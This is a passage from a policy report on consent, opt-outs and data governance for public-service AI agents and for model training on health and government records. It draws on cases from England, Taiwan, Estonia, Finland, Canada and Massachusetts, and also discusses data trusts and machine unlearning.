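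The same consultation shows that this argument fails for some people. In separate interviews and small groups, many transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse feared that someone could use even secure, de-identified data against them. A rule that seems reasonable for the average patient can endanger a woman whose former husband works in a hospital.

A government can use different approaches to consent for different systems. Specific consent suits an agent that looks up one family's file, because the agent is already talking to the family. For a model trained on a whole population's data, the realistic choice is between an opt-out and oversight alone.

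### When saying no has a cost

According to the GDPR's explanatory notes, consent is unlikely to be freely given where one side has much more power than the other, such as when a public authority asks a person for consent. Someone who needs disability benefit, for instance, can hardly get it from another provider.

Parents can face this problem in private health care too. CalMatters' *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (2026) describes Shira Fischer, a Boston doctor who was looking for a speech pathologist for her child in 2022, when most appointments were online. The consent form said the provider would record the appointment. Fischer, who works in health policy, read the form, but many parents would have signed it without reading it to get the appointment.

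Whether consent is free depends in practice on what happens to people who refuse. A mother applying for a grant consents reasonably freely to using an agent if she could get the same grant equally fast from a caseworker, but not if the alternative is a phone line with a two-hour wait, even if the consent form says her choice is voluntary. Governments that introduce agents to save money will be tempted to let the alternative get worse, so consent that was free at launch may not be free five years later.

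It also matters which uses of the data the agency bundles into one request for consent. The agent needs to see the boy's diagnosis to help with the grant, but it does not need to train on the diagnosis or show it to another department. If one "I agree" button covers all three uses, the family has to accept the other two to get help with the ramp.

### Who decides for children

People whose records began at birth had no say in the early ones, and their parents may have had little say either. English schools do not need consent from parents or pupils to submit the data the law requires, and England's national opt-out covers health and care data but not school records.

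Even for health data, opting a child out takes more effort than opting out an adult. According to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026), one form given to the family doctor covered the whole family until the process changed in 2018. After that, anyone aged 13 or over could register the national opt-out online, but parents of younger children had to post a separate paper form.

Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, studied a surge in opt-outs in June 2021. That month, the share of people in their thirties who had opted out rose from 3.15% to 6.37%, while the share of children under 10 rose only from 1.25% to 1.38%. Many people in their thirties have young children, so a good number of parents probably opted out themselves but didn't opt their children out. They may have minded less about their children's records, but the paper form for opting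 children out is at least as likely an explanation.

Taiwan gives children more say. Under the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (2025), a parent or other legal representative decides for a child under seven. From seven to 17, the representative makes the opt-out request but needs the child's agreement. The same rule therefore covers a seven-year-old, who will not understand secondary use, and a 15-year-old who has seen a psychiatrist and might understand it very well.

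Neither country's rule covers what happens when the child grows up. An agent that has helped a family since their son was seven may hold eleven years of notes about him when he turns 18, all saved with his mother's permission. He should be able to see the notes, and the agency should ask him whether to keep them.

### England's opt-outs

England has the longest experience with opt-outs from health data. In 2012, Parliament passed a law requiring family doctors to upload patients' records to a central database for research and planning, under a programme called care.data. The government was supposed to inform every household by leaflet in January 2014. According to *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data*, the leaflet had no clear instructions for opting out and no form for doing so. In a survey of 1,400 people, 23% remembered receiving it and 45% did not understand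 the scheme. Of 600 family doctors surveyed, 80% felt they did not know enough about the scheme. The government closed the programme in 2016.

In May 2021, the government tried again with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a similar database in which codes would replace patients' names. It gave people about six weeks to opt out. Campaigners publicised the deadline, and 1.34 million people registered a national opt-out in June alone, compared with about 107,000 in May (Kelly, *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*). Ministers postponed the scheme and then dropped its start date.

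The table combines figures from Tazare and colleagues, medConfidential and Understanding Patient Data.

| Date | National opt-outs | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016, after care.data (under an earlier name) | 1.23 million | 2.2% |
| End of May 2021 | 1.68 million | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 3.02 million | 4.97% |
| November 2021 | Not given | 5.39% |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million | 5.6% |
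| End of May 2026 | Not given | 5.62% |

The government withdrew the plan that people were objecting to, but five years later the opt-out rate was slightly higher than when the surge ended. A government that loses people's trust over one project should therefore expect to do without their data in later ones.

Many of the objectors also seem to have used the wrong one of England's two opt-outs. A "type 1" opt-out stops records from leaving the family doctor's practice for anything but the patient's own care. The national opt-out, according to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*, stops the national data body from passing records on. The 2021 scheme was about family doctors' records, so people who wanted to keep theirs out needed a type 1 opt-out, but medConfidential reports that NHS England clearly signposted only the national one. National opt-outs roughly doubled, while type 1 opt-outs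 rose by about a quarter.

The distinction also mattered for Foresight, the paused AI model trained on the records of 57 million people. According to medConfidential, the pandemic collection of family doctors' records applied type 1 opt-outs but not national ones. Someone who had registered only the national opt-out, believing it kept them out of research, could therefore have had their records used to train Foresight.

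Palantir, an American data company, has prompted the latest rise in opt-outs. It supplies the Federated Data Platform, which connects NHS organisations' data. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on an August letter to MPs from the minister James Frith. He counted about 60,000 more national opt-outs in four months and worried that mistrust of the company was making people less willing to share data. (Frith also put the opt-out rate before the 2021 scheme at below 1%, which does not match the published figures.) But the opt-out does not currently apply to the platform, as another minister confirmed in an April parliamentary answer, *NHS* (Ahmed, 2026). People who opt out because of Palantir therefore withdraw their data from medical research they may support, while the platform can still use it.

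In the Understanding Patient Data survey, 27% said they had opted out, about five times the official rate, so roughly four in five of them were probably mistaken. These respondents were more confident than average in NHS security and more supportive of using patient data for digital tools. Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out reflects caution and a wish for control more than outright opposition. That may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it because most of these respondents had probably not opted out.

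Participants in the Thinks Insight & Strategy consultation asked for a single place to make their choices, the option to allow some uses of their data and refuse others, and occasional reminders of what they had chosen. In the main discussions, 77% of participants would remove the opt-out for planning and improving NHS services, but most wanted to keep it for research, partly because companies might profit. They also noticed that planning and research overlap. An AI model that predicts hospital admissions could count as either, so officials could avoid the opt-out by classifying the project as planning.

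The question will come up again soon, because the government wants to combine each patient's data in England into a single record. An agent could use such a record far more easily than today's scattered files. The Health Bill that would create the record was still before Parliament on 1 December. That day, the PoliticsHome opinion article *The single patient record must have trust built into it from* (2026) called for patients' rights to be written into the bill.

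### Canada, Taiwan and Estonia

In October 2018, Global News reported that Statistics Canada planned to collect the bank transactions of 500,000 households directly from the banks, without asking the account holders or letting them opt out. The agency wanted better figures on spending and debt, and fewer people were answering its surveys. It planned to remove names after receiving the data, and it had a good record of protecting confidentiality. The public still objected, and the agency put the project on hold within weeks.

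In December 2019, Daniel Therrien, then the federal Privacy Commissioner, recommended that Statistics Canada not go ahead with its original design for collecting people's transaction records, and the agency agreed. A full list of someone's transactions can show where they go, what they read and which doctors they pay, and Therrien doubted that the agency needed so much detail for its purpose. The agency had treated its legal power to demand records as sufficient justification. Canada's Privacy Act does not require that a collection be necessary and proportionate, and Therrien wanted Parliament to add that test.

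Taiwan's compulsory health insurance gives one public insurer the claims records of almost the whole population. Researchers have used them in more than 9,000 papers, according to the National Health Insurance Administration, which runs the scheme. Campaigners first demanded the right to opt out in 2012 (Taiwan Association for Human Rights, 2022), and the Constitutional Court ruled on the dispute in August 2022. According to Juang and Niu's *Constitutional Court Found National Health Insurance Database Lacking Proper Privacy Protection*, the court upheld the rule that allows research without consent. But it also held that the law was too vague about how the insurer could share the data and gave people no way to stop the sharing. The court gave the government three years to fix both problems.

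The insurer opened an interim opt-out on 12 August 2025, the day the deadline expired. The legislature passed a permanent law that December, according to the law firm Lee and Li, and left the cabinet to set the start date. From that date, the authorities must stop accepting new research applications for 30 days while people decide whether to opt out. Anyone who has not objected by the end of that period is "deemed to have consented", though they can still opt out later. The Taipei Times (2025) criticised the law for making participation the default and treating the right to opt out as enough to protect people's autonomy.

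The criticism is fair about the word "consent", because people who never heard about the choice have not consented. "Opt-out" would be a more accurate term for the law to use. The law does let people withdraw all or part of their data. It also bars applicants from using the data for profit and requires them to pay a share into the insurance fund if their results later bring industrial benefits. The National Health Insurance Administration promises in its public Q&A, *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025), that opting out will not affect anyone's insurance. But government agencies that need the data for their legal duties can still get the records of people who have opted out, so the opt-out would give little protection against a state-run agent.

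Estonia uses specific consent and has built a service to record it. When a company wants data from a state database, for example to check a loan applicant's income, the person logs in to the state portal and sees who is asking, for which data and for what purpose. If they agree, the service records their consent and the data can be sent over X-Road, the national data exchange. They can later withdraw consent in the same portal. The service is mainly for sharing data with companies, since Estonian public bodies usually exchange records under legislation, without asking for consent. How often people use it depends on how many companies offer services that people think are worth sharing their data for.

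This arrangement would suit an agent that retrieves records. The state, not the agent, holds the permission, so a withdrawal stops the next request even if the agent malfunctions or its operator wants to ignore the withdrawal. Withdrawal cannot recall a copy that the company has already received.

### Do opt-outs ruin the data?

Researchers often warn that opt-outs damage medical databases, but medConfidential replies that nobody has shown any material harm. The evidence suggests that the warning is exaggerated overall, but that opt-outs could leave serious gaps in the data on particular groups.

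Losing some records at random does little damage to a study. Tazare and colleagues imagined a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of the adults opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did.

The greater danger is that people who opt out differ from those who stay, and they do differ somewhat. In June 2021, 5.5% of women had opted out, compared with 4.4% of men. The rate ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, but was not clearly related to local deprivation. A few GP practices may account for some of the local differences. Earlier research suggested that some doctors had opted their patients out by default, and medConfidential says that fewer than ten practices account for a tenth of England's type 1 opt-outs.

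A low national opt-out rate can hide a much higher rate among people with a particular disease. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and 20% of those who have it opt out because they fear exposure, while only 5% of everyone else does. The national opt-out rate would be about 5.2%, close to the actual rate, but the remaining records would show the disease in 0.84% of people instead of 1%. A health service that relied on this figure would plan for about a sixth too few patients.

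Opt-outs could also create false links. If people with anxiety and people with a certain cancer were both unusually likely to opt out, a study of those who remained might find a false connection between the two conditions. Tazare and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure the true effect, because the records needed to measure it are missing. According to NHS Digital's guidance on its data releases, researchers learn how many patients it has removed, but they cannot tell from that number what those patients were like.

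This uncertainty also weakens medConfidential's argument that if opt-outs had harmed pandemic research, scientists would have said so loudly. If scientists could not detect a bias in the data, they could not have reported it.

Asking everyone for permission first would lose many more people's records than letting them opt out. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that had asked a total of 161,604 patients for consent to use their medical records. About two-thirds agreed. Those who agreed often differed from the rest in age, sex, race, education, income or health, but the differences were not in a consistent direction, so researchers could not apply a standard correction. UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people and recruited about 5.5% of them. A similar share of people have used England's national opt-out, which leaves everyone else's records available. The difference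 is huge, although the comparison is not quite fair because joining UK Biobank meant attending an appointment and giving blood.

Letting people refuse therefore does little harm to AI training if 5% opt out. A model trained on data from 54 million people instead of 57 million will hardly be worse on average. Its developers should still check how it performs for groups with high opt-out rates before anyone relies on it for those groups.

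### One permission, many steps

With a conventional form, a person agrees to something, an office does it, and the matter ends. An agent may turn one request into dozens of actions. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent trying to book a restaurant. It sends the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and it tries another. The first restaurant keeps the address even though the user got no booking there.

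The consequences would be more serious in public services. If the mother asks an agent to find someone to install a ramp, it might describe her son's condition to four builders before one accepts the job. She agreed to the task and would probably have agreed to the first message, but she never decided that four local firms should know about her son's cerebral palsy.

Withdrawing consent through one agent can also fail to stop the others. The council's agent might ask a housing association's agent to check whether the building is suitable. If the mother then tells the council's agent to stop, the housing association's agent may carry on as if it still had permission, using information it has already stored. The experts met to anticipate likely failures, so this is a prediction and not a record of real cases.

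Asking a parent to approve every step would recreate the problem with cookie banners, which people accept without reading. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask only when it departs from what the user would expect, though they admit that nobody knows where to set the threshold. For the most sensitive steps, they propose fixed barriers in the software that the agent's reasoning cannot override. For instance, a public agency could prevent its agent from sending any diagnosis outside government until the parent has logged in again and approved the recipient. Each permission should also have an expiry date, so that it ends even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

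Some evidence suggests that people want separate permissions for using their data and for sharing it. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 80 older adults talk to a voice agent called ARC over three days. ARC asked about their health, daily activities and memories, and used summaries of earlier sessions to personalize later ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average comfort was 5.50 with ARC using their data for their own support, and 5.16 with sharing it through ARC with clinicians and with family or friends who help care for them.

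The gap between the ratings for sharing and for ARC's own use is small, and the study's design may have widened it. Participants rated sharing on the second day and ARC's own use on the third, when they knew the agent better. They were also more familiar with technology than many older people. The differences between kinds of data were larger. People were most comfortable with the use of basic facts such as their age (5.89) and least comfortable with the use of life stories they had told the agent (4.59), which are the kind of data a relational agent's memory collects.

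Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions that people can revise, so that someone could let the agent use their sleep data but keep it out of summaries for their daughter. Their study did not cover sharing data with a benefits office. People who hesitate to let a daughter see their sleep data might well object to a fraud investigator seeing it, but researchers would need to ask them to find out.

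### Taking records back out of a model

Opting out is usually not retroactive, as Taiwan's law specifies. In Britain, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government research database, receives no new data about a patient who opts out, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*. This does limited harm in an ordinary study, because the study ends and its published averages reveal little about anyone. But a model trained on the patient's records may remain in use for years, with traces of those records in its weights.

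When a person asks for their data to be removed after a model has been trained, the surest remedy is to delete their records from the training data and train a new model from scratch, so that it learns nothing from them. This is expensive, and it works only if the developer has kept everyone else's data. It also doesn't change copies of the old model that other organisations have adapted. Pistilli and Trevelin report that France's data protection authority recommends periodic retraining to honour such requests where the burden is not disproportionate, but they doubt that this is practical for large models.

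Developers can make retraining faster by preparing for withdrawals when they first train a model. In a method called SISA, they divide the training data into separate shards, train a small model on each, and combine the models' outputs by vote. They also save each model at several stages of its training. When a person withdraws, they find the shard that contains the person's records, go back to the version of its model saved before it was trained on them, and retrain from there. Bourtoule and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2021, removed data 4.63 times as fast as with full retraining on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast on a set of images.

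SISA works best when withdrawals are occasional. England recently had 60,000 opt-outs in four months, or about 500 a day. At that rate, if a model's data were split into 20 shards, a single day's withdrawals would almost certainly affect all 20, and most of the saving would disappear. Small models each trained on a twentieth of the data may also be less accurate than one trained on all of it, which is a serious drawback for a large language model.

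A cheaper group of methods, often called approximate unlearning, leaves most of the model alone and adjusts its weights until it seems to have lost the unwanted information. It is hard to be sure that the information is gone. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models that had gone through this process while keeping their general usefulness. On average, the models retained about 21% of the information that was meant to be removed. After the researchers compressed the models, a common step to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to about 83%. A government that relied on such a method might tell people in good faith that it had removed their data when most of it could still be recovered.

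Because these remedies are weak, people must be able to opt out before training. Thirty days' notice may be enough for a research database that people can leave later, but with a model, those thirty days may be their only effective chance to opt out. An agency planning to train on public records should announce the project by name and tell people which opt-out applies. It should also say how often it will retrain the model, so that someone who opts out in March knows whether their records will be gone from it by June or only when the agency replaces it.

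## Who holds the data and grants access

Even when people can opt out of a project, someone has to decide what happens to the records of those who stay in. In most countries, the body that holds the records decides. Finland gives much of this responsibility to a national permit office, and several countries let approved users work on records only inside a secure environment. A fourth idea, the data trust, would give the decision to trustees who answer to the people in the records. The first three arrangements developed around research projects, which have a fixed purpose and an end date, so they suit training a model better than running an agent that opens people's files every day.

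### When each custodian decides

A researcher who wants hospital records applies to the hospital, and one who wants benefit records applies to the benefits agency. Staff or a committee at each custodian judge the request. They know the data, including which fields are unreliable, and are responsible if something goes wrong. Fees can be modest, as at Kela, Finland's benefits agency, which charges €1,000 for a research permit in 2026, or €150 for a thesis.

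Projects that need data from several custodians take much longer. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions*, which draws largely on Dutch experience, describes researchers who face a separate committee and separate fees for each source and may wait many months for approval. Custodians also differ in what data they release. Statistics Netherlands makes accredited institutions use its own secure environment, whereas the Royal Free hospital trust sent DeepMind identifiable records.

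A custodian can judge a request for data poorly when it wants the project that would use the data. The Royal Free, a London NHS trust, wanted a kidney app and also decided whether the app's developer, DeepMind, should have the patient records. Anindya Sen argues that custodians in Canada refuse too many requests because they gain nothing from other people's research. Having an outside body decide on access might correct both problems.

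### Finland's permit office

Finland created Findata in 2019 so that one application could replace several. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply to it when they want to combine records from several custodians or use records from private clinics and care providers. HealthHub Finland's *How to navigate the Finnish Health Data Landscape* (2026), a handbook for small companies, explains that an applicant must name a legal purpose, list the data it wants and show that less sensitive data would not be enough. If Findata approves the application, the applicant works on coded records in a secure environment.

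*Electrothermal bipolar vessel sealing devices are associated with lower rates*, a study of operations for vulvar cancer, used patients' records without their consent, as its Findata permits allowed. The surgeons hid very small counts in their tables, and Findata was responsible for ensuring that the results identified nobody.

It is unclear whether companies can use records of individual people to train commercial AI. The handbook gives a firm training a model to predict hospital readmissions as an example of secondary use, and it lists "development and innovation" among the law's purposes. But Suomi.fi's *Data permit for secondary use social and health register data*, a page on the government's service portal, lists only research, statistics, official planning and reporting, and teaching as purposes for such records, and not product development. A company that wants them for a commercial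 model therefore has a strong reason to call its work scientific research, as it does under the GDPR.

Findata has three months to decide once an application is complete, and can take three more in difficult cases. Its median decision time in 2024 was 82 days, according to Findata's annual review, as quoted in *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025) by Quantify Research, a firm that applies for permits. After a permit is granted, the applicant still has to wait for the data.

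*European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of 430 Finnish doctors in which 79% said the permit process had become more complex and 42% said they had not started a study because of such problems. Brück and colleagues also estimate that Finland issued 46.9% fewer permits for research on hospital registers in 2023 than it would have without the new law.

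That estimate is probably too high. A study of three hospitals used to need three permits and now needs one from Findata. Findata's permits covered more than two hospitals each on average, but the estimate counts each permit once. Counting each permit once per hospital, as the paper does elsewhere, would reduce the shortfall to between a quarter and a third. This is still a large loss of research, if the projection is right. Permit counts also don't measure how much misuse the law prevented.

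Finland has since loosened the rules, with most changes taking effect on 1 May 2026. According to Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a law firm's summary, applicants who need data from several public custodians can now apply either to Findata or to the custodians themselves. Findata can also allow work in a secure environment abroad. Researchers, not Findata, are now responsible for making their results anonymous before taking them out of the secure environment, though they can ask for help. That seems reasonable for a table of averages, but if the same rule covers trained models, a company hoping to sell a model would decide for itself whether patients could be identified from the weights.

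Findata also has little authority over AI that clinicians use to treat people. According to HealthHub Finland, such a tool usually needs no Findata permit because treatment is primary use. The hospital or regional health authority controls that use under other laws. Findata might therefore review the training of a medical agent on old records but have no role when the agent later opens a patient's file during treatment.

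### Inside a trusted research environment

A custodian or permit office can require approved users to work in a trusted research environment, which limits what they can do with the records. Users log in remotely and analyse the data with the software provided. Before they can take out a table or chart, it normally has to pass a check for anything that could identify a person. British environments use a set of rules called the Five Safes, which *Mining Canada's Health Data* (Hobson, 2025) lists as projects, people, data, settings and outputs.

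OpenSAFELY, an English platform for family doctors' records, has stricter access rules than most. Researchers write their code using dummy data and submit it to run on real records that they never see. The platform publishes a log of the code it has run, so outsiders can check what each project did.

*User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of teams studying heart disease in Denmark, Finland, France and Norway. Researchers starting in 2022 could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data. Some of the teams waited 18 months, which left them less than six months for the analysis. The teams could export only figures that covered a minimum number of people, between five and ten depending on the institution. In most of the countries, someone outside the team reviewed each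 export, which caused significant delays.

Computing power was also limited. Analysts who wanted to train machine-learning models had to request more through a slow, unclear process, and they made do with subsets of the data and mock records. Their models predicted heart disease and strokes, and a large language model would need far more computing power than those models did.

The fees are small next to the cost of building an AI product. France's secure data centre charges €2,120 to set up a project, according to CASD's *Price List*. In Statistics Finland's worked example, a project combines the agency's own datasets with health data approved by Findata. The licence costs €1,600, preparing the data costs €3,295, and remote access for two users costs about €505 for the first three months, all before tax and Findata's own charges. Higher fees would deter university departments, which may struggle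 to pay such sums, more than AI companies.

The export check is harder to apply to a trained AI model than to a table, because a reviewer can see that a table has a cell with only two patients but can't read a model's weights in the same way. One answer is to keep the model inside the environment, as NHS England did with Foresight, but then no public agent can use it.

### What makes a data trust a trust

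Findata and the custodians have legal duties to patients but do not act on their behalf, as a trustee would. In English law, for example, a grandmother can put a house in trust for her grandchildren. The trustee becomes the legal owner but must manage the house for the grandchildren's benefit, cannot profit from it without permission, and has to account for every decision. If the trustee breaches these duties, the grandchildren can ask a court to order compensation and appoint a new trustee.

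The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence applied this idea to data in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019). Because one person has almost no bargaining power against a large organisation, they proposed that people pool their legal rights over their data, such as the right to get a copy or to object to a use, and appoint trustees to exercise those rights for them. The members would both set up the trust and benefit from it. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different aims, so that people could choose one and switch if they were unhappy with it. For example, one trust might favour medical research and another might refuse all commercial use.

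The trustee's undivided loyalty is the essential part. A trustee may not pursue its own interests, as a company may within the terms of a contract, or balance patients' interests against a minister's, as an advisory committee may.

Canadian law already has a limited version of this duty. In *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a doctor owns the medical file but holds the information in it for the patient in a way that resembles a trust, so the patient can see the file. The decision did not give patients a trustee to negotiate who else may use the information.

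### Toronto's Urban Data Trust

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a competition in 2017 to plan a new district called Quayside on Toronto's waterfront. The plans included sensors in streets and buildings, and Torontonians wanted to know who would control the data. In 2019 the company proposed an Urban Data Trust, a non-profit with a five-member board. Anyone who wanted to collect data in the district, including Sidewalk Labs, would submit an assessment of the purpose and risks. The board would approve or refuse, and fees from applicants would help pay its costs.

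This was not a trust in Delacroix and Lawrence's sense, and Sidewalk Labs acknowledged that it was not one in the legal sense either. People walking past the sensors would not have pooled their rights or chosen a trustee. If they disliked the board's decisions, they could not have switched to another trust and would have had to avoid the district. Sidewalk Labs, which expected to use the data, had also designed the body that would judge its requests.

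In October 2019, Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the site, got Sidewalk Labs to drop its proposed "data trust". The company abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty, so the trust's board never considered a request. We can learn from this how a company used the word "trust", but little about how a real trust would perform.

### A trust for family doctors' records

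An English pilot was much closer to the original idea. In 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, chose a General Practice Data Trust as one of its three pilots. After the mass opt-out of 2021, some people who had refused to share their records with a government database might be willing to share them through trustees who answered to patients. Researchers discussed this possibility with people who had opted out. Participants saw attractions in such a trust but had questions about who would run it and pay for it. The pilot did not lead to a working trust that releases records.

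A data trust for medical records would face a legal difficulty that applies to most government data. Family doctors are the controllers of the records, so trustees would need either the practices' cooperation or a copy from every patient. The GDPR gives people a right to move their data to another organisation, but only where the organisation holding the data relies on consent or a contract, and public services mostly rely on neither. The right to have data erased is similarly limited. Patients who joined a trust would therefore bring it fewer rights over their medical records than over their fitness-tracker data.

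Other obstacles help explain why so few data trusts operate. English law does not generally treat information as property, so Delacroix and Lawrence proposed putting rights over data into the trust instead. No court has settled whether people can transfer those rights to a trust. A trust also starts with no members, while England's health service has most patients' records by default. Trustees who may have to pay for their mistakes need lawyers, insurance and technical staff. Charging researchers for access would bring in income, but it would also give trustees a reason to approve requests.

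### Supervising an agent in daily use

If a public agent looked up one record a week for each of 100,000 families, it would make 5.2 million lookups a year. By comparison, Findata made 340 decisions in 2024. No committee could approve each lookup, so someone would have to set the rules in advance, have software enforce them, and check the logs afterwards.

| Arrangement | Before the agent starts | While it is running |
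|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Decides which facts the agent may request | Can log or refuse each request, but cannot see what the agent does with the answer |
| Permit office | Can review how developers trained the model | Usually has no role |
| Trusted research environment | Can contain training and testing | Cannot hold the conversation, because the replies concern identifiable people |
| Data trust | Can negotiate terms for its members | Could inspect logs, pursue complaints and withdraw permission, if it had the legal power |

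Data custodians are in the best position to control retrieval because an agent can't retrieve data unless their systems respond to its request. But a hospital that confirms a boy's diagnosis to a council's agent can't see whether the agent then saves the diagnosis in its memory. The council controls that memory and also wants the agent to succeed.

A trustee's duty would fill this gap better than a permit because the duty lasts as long as the membership does. The trustee could check a sample of what the agent had stored about members and demand corrections. This would require skilled staff and a legal right to see the logs, and no data trust has shown it can do this. A government could give the same right to an independent inspector without creating a trust, though members could not replace an inspector who served them badly.

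### Canada's two health data platforms

Canada is spending heavily on access to health records before settling these questions. Its largest project is VITAL, which began with a hospital data network in Ontario. The Government of Canada (2026) announced $100 million for the platform in June, on top of an earlier commitment of up to $30 million and $24.5 million from the Canada Foundation for Innovation. The first phase connects 160 hospitals in Ontario, Alberta and Quebec that serve more than 20 million people.

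VITAL's de-identified, nearly live data include doctors' notes, medical images and prescriptions, according to the University of Toronto's *Health data initiative led by Unity Health, U of T researchers*. The platform is federated, so each province's data stay in that province and users reach them through a connected system. Each province keeps ownership and oversight of its hospitals' data, and the platform includes Indigenous-led governance of Indigenous data.

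Provincial control keeps a single national decision from binding everyone. It may also bring back the delays of asking several custodians, since a developer who wants to train on data from all three provinces may need approval from each. If one province refused, the model would not be trained on its patients' data and might work less well for them.

The government presents VITAL as a resource for business as well as research. It counts more than 80 Canadian companies working with health data and AI, and says the platform will give them something national "to build on". In its announcement, the government does not explain whether a company may train a model on the records, take its weights off the platform or sell the result. One of VITAL's leaders described a trial, with 15,000 patients and 2,000 health workers, of an AI tool for hospital staff that identifies delirium. VITAL's records are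 de-identified, so they could help train a relational agent but not personalize one.

The second project, the Health Sector Data Space, also gets $100 million. The federal government is creating it with the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI), which compiles national health statistics. CIHI (2025) reported that provincial and federal deputy health ministers have endorsed its wider plan for managing health data. The institute is also developing a national governance model that includes patients and Indigenous leaders. The plan mentions responsible use of AI but sets no terms for companies that want to train AI systems.

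Santis Health's *AI for All* (2026), a consultancy's response to the national strategy, says the value of both platforms is "locked away from innovators" without clear rules on access, and calls for opening them to industry. Hobson, writing for the Public Policy Forum after consulting drug and device companies among others, goes further. Hobson argues that the law should expressly allow AI training on personal health data, and that Canada should consider including everyone's anonymized data unless they opt out.

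Clear rules would help patients as well as companies, because at present neither can tell what VITAL will permit. But Hobson's evidence that Canadians would accept sharing by default is thin. It includes a patients' network whose 850,000 contributors chose to take part, which is little indication of how people would feel about being included without being asked.

### What the Massachusetts contract settles

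When a government brings in an AI company, the contract does much of the governing. Massachusetts is a useful example because its officials have described theirs in some detail. In February 2026 Governor Maura Healey announced that about 40,000 state employees would get an assistant based on ChatGPT. It is a tool for staff, and residents do not talk to it. But some of those employees handle tax records, medical histories and benefit claims, as CommonWealth Beacon pointed out. (Healey called the state the first to do this. Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists four states that already had similar tools.)

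The first question is who may train AI models on the data. Jason Snyder, Massachusetts's technology secretary, told CommonWealth Beacon that the state's contract with OpenAI bans using state data to train AI models and requires OpenAI to keep the data in Massachusetts. The state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* promises only that the assistant does not train "public AI models", which could allow a private model to be trained for the state. In February, campaigners complained in Action Network's *Tell Gov. Healey* that the state had not released the contract. Residents need the exact text to know which promise it contains.

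A ban on training doesn't cover ChatGPT's memory. According to the FAQ page for employees, that memory may retain specific details from earlier conversations, such as a user's preferences and role. Those examples are harmless, but it could retain much more if a caseworker discussed the same family with ChatGPT every week. The state was still developing a separate workspace for regulated health data when Snyder gave the interview.

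In another Massachusetts project, a pilot at the state's food-benefits agency, AI transcribes eligibility calls and drafts a summary, which a caseworker reviews and saves in the caller's record, The Shoestring (2026) reported. The agency says it will keep the summaries in state-owned systems. This is better than leaving them in a vendor's memory, because the usual rules on access and retention apply.

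Massachusetts has also planned a "data commons" to supply data for AI development. The Shoestring's *Mass. resident data may train the next generation of AI* (2026) found that its organisers would accept de-identified health information and encouraged companies of any size to take part. They had not awarded a contract by June, and the project was under review. One state contract could keep a resident's data out of OpenAI's training while the data commons offered developers a de-identified version of the same person's records.

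### Who owns the model and shares the gains

OpenAI owns the model that Massachusetts uses, which is fair because the company built it without the state's records. Ownership is harder to settle when a model is built mainly from public records. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London gave DeepMind about a million eye scans to train a system that detects disease. The hospital kept the cleaned-up dataset, a lasting asset that it could use for other research, and DeepMind promised it free use of any approved product for an initial five years. Other hospitals whose patients had the same diseases got no such promise.

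A public body can ask for money instead. Several English hospital trusts took shares in Sensyne Health, a company that analysed their patients' de-identified data, and were promised royalties. Sensyne nearly ran out of cash in 2022 and left the stock market, and the shares lost almost all their value. Shares also give a hospital a financial interest in approving the company's next request. A lower price or a free licence for the whole public service is harder to lose than shares and easier to explain to patients. Taiwan's rule that successful users must pay into the health insurance fund is similarly appealing because the fund insures everyone who supplied data.

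### Foreign access and the cost of leaving

A government may be able to demand data even when they are stored in another country. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can order an American company to produce data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. Hobson gives this as a reason for Canada to build its own health data cloud. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French approval. Forster and colleagues report that the secure environment they had planned to use in France was judged unsuitable because of foreign ownership, and that their application changed from the whole population to a random sample of 12 million people.

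A government can encrypt stored records and keep the keys itself. This protects the records less when an agent uses them, because a model normally has to process a readable version of a file to answer a question about it. Specialised hardware can shield data during processing, but the surest protection is to send the company running the model less data, such as a yes-or-no answer instead of a tax return.

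How hard it is for a government to change AI suppliers depends on what it would have to rebuild. Its official records stay where they are, but its staff's saved instructions, the connections to its databases and the agent's memory may be harder to move. If the memory consists of plain-text notes, another company's model can read them, provided the contract gives the government a right to export them. A customized version of a closed model usually can't be moved, because it normally runs only on its owner's systems. A badly handled change would also harm a relational agent's users, who might have to explain their lives again to a replacement.

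Prices are falling, which makes long contracts risky. Massachusetts agreed to pay $13 per user per month, falling towards $9 as more staff joined, according to Hoodline's *Healey's ChatGPT Gamble Hands 40,000 State Workers an AI Sidekick* (2026). At $9, 40,000 users would cost $4.3 million a year, which matches the figure CommonWealth Beacon gives for the three-year contract. Seven months after Governor Healey's announcement, OpenAI offered every American state and local government half-price usage with no licence fee, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*.

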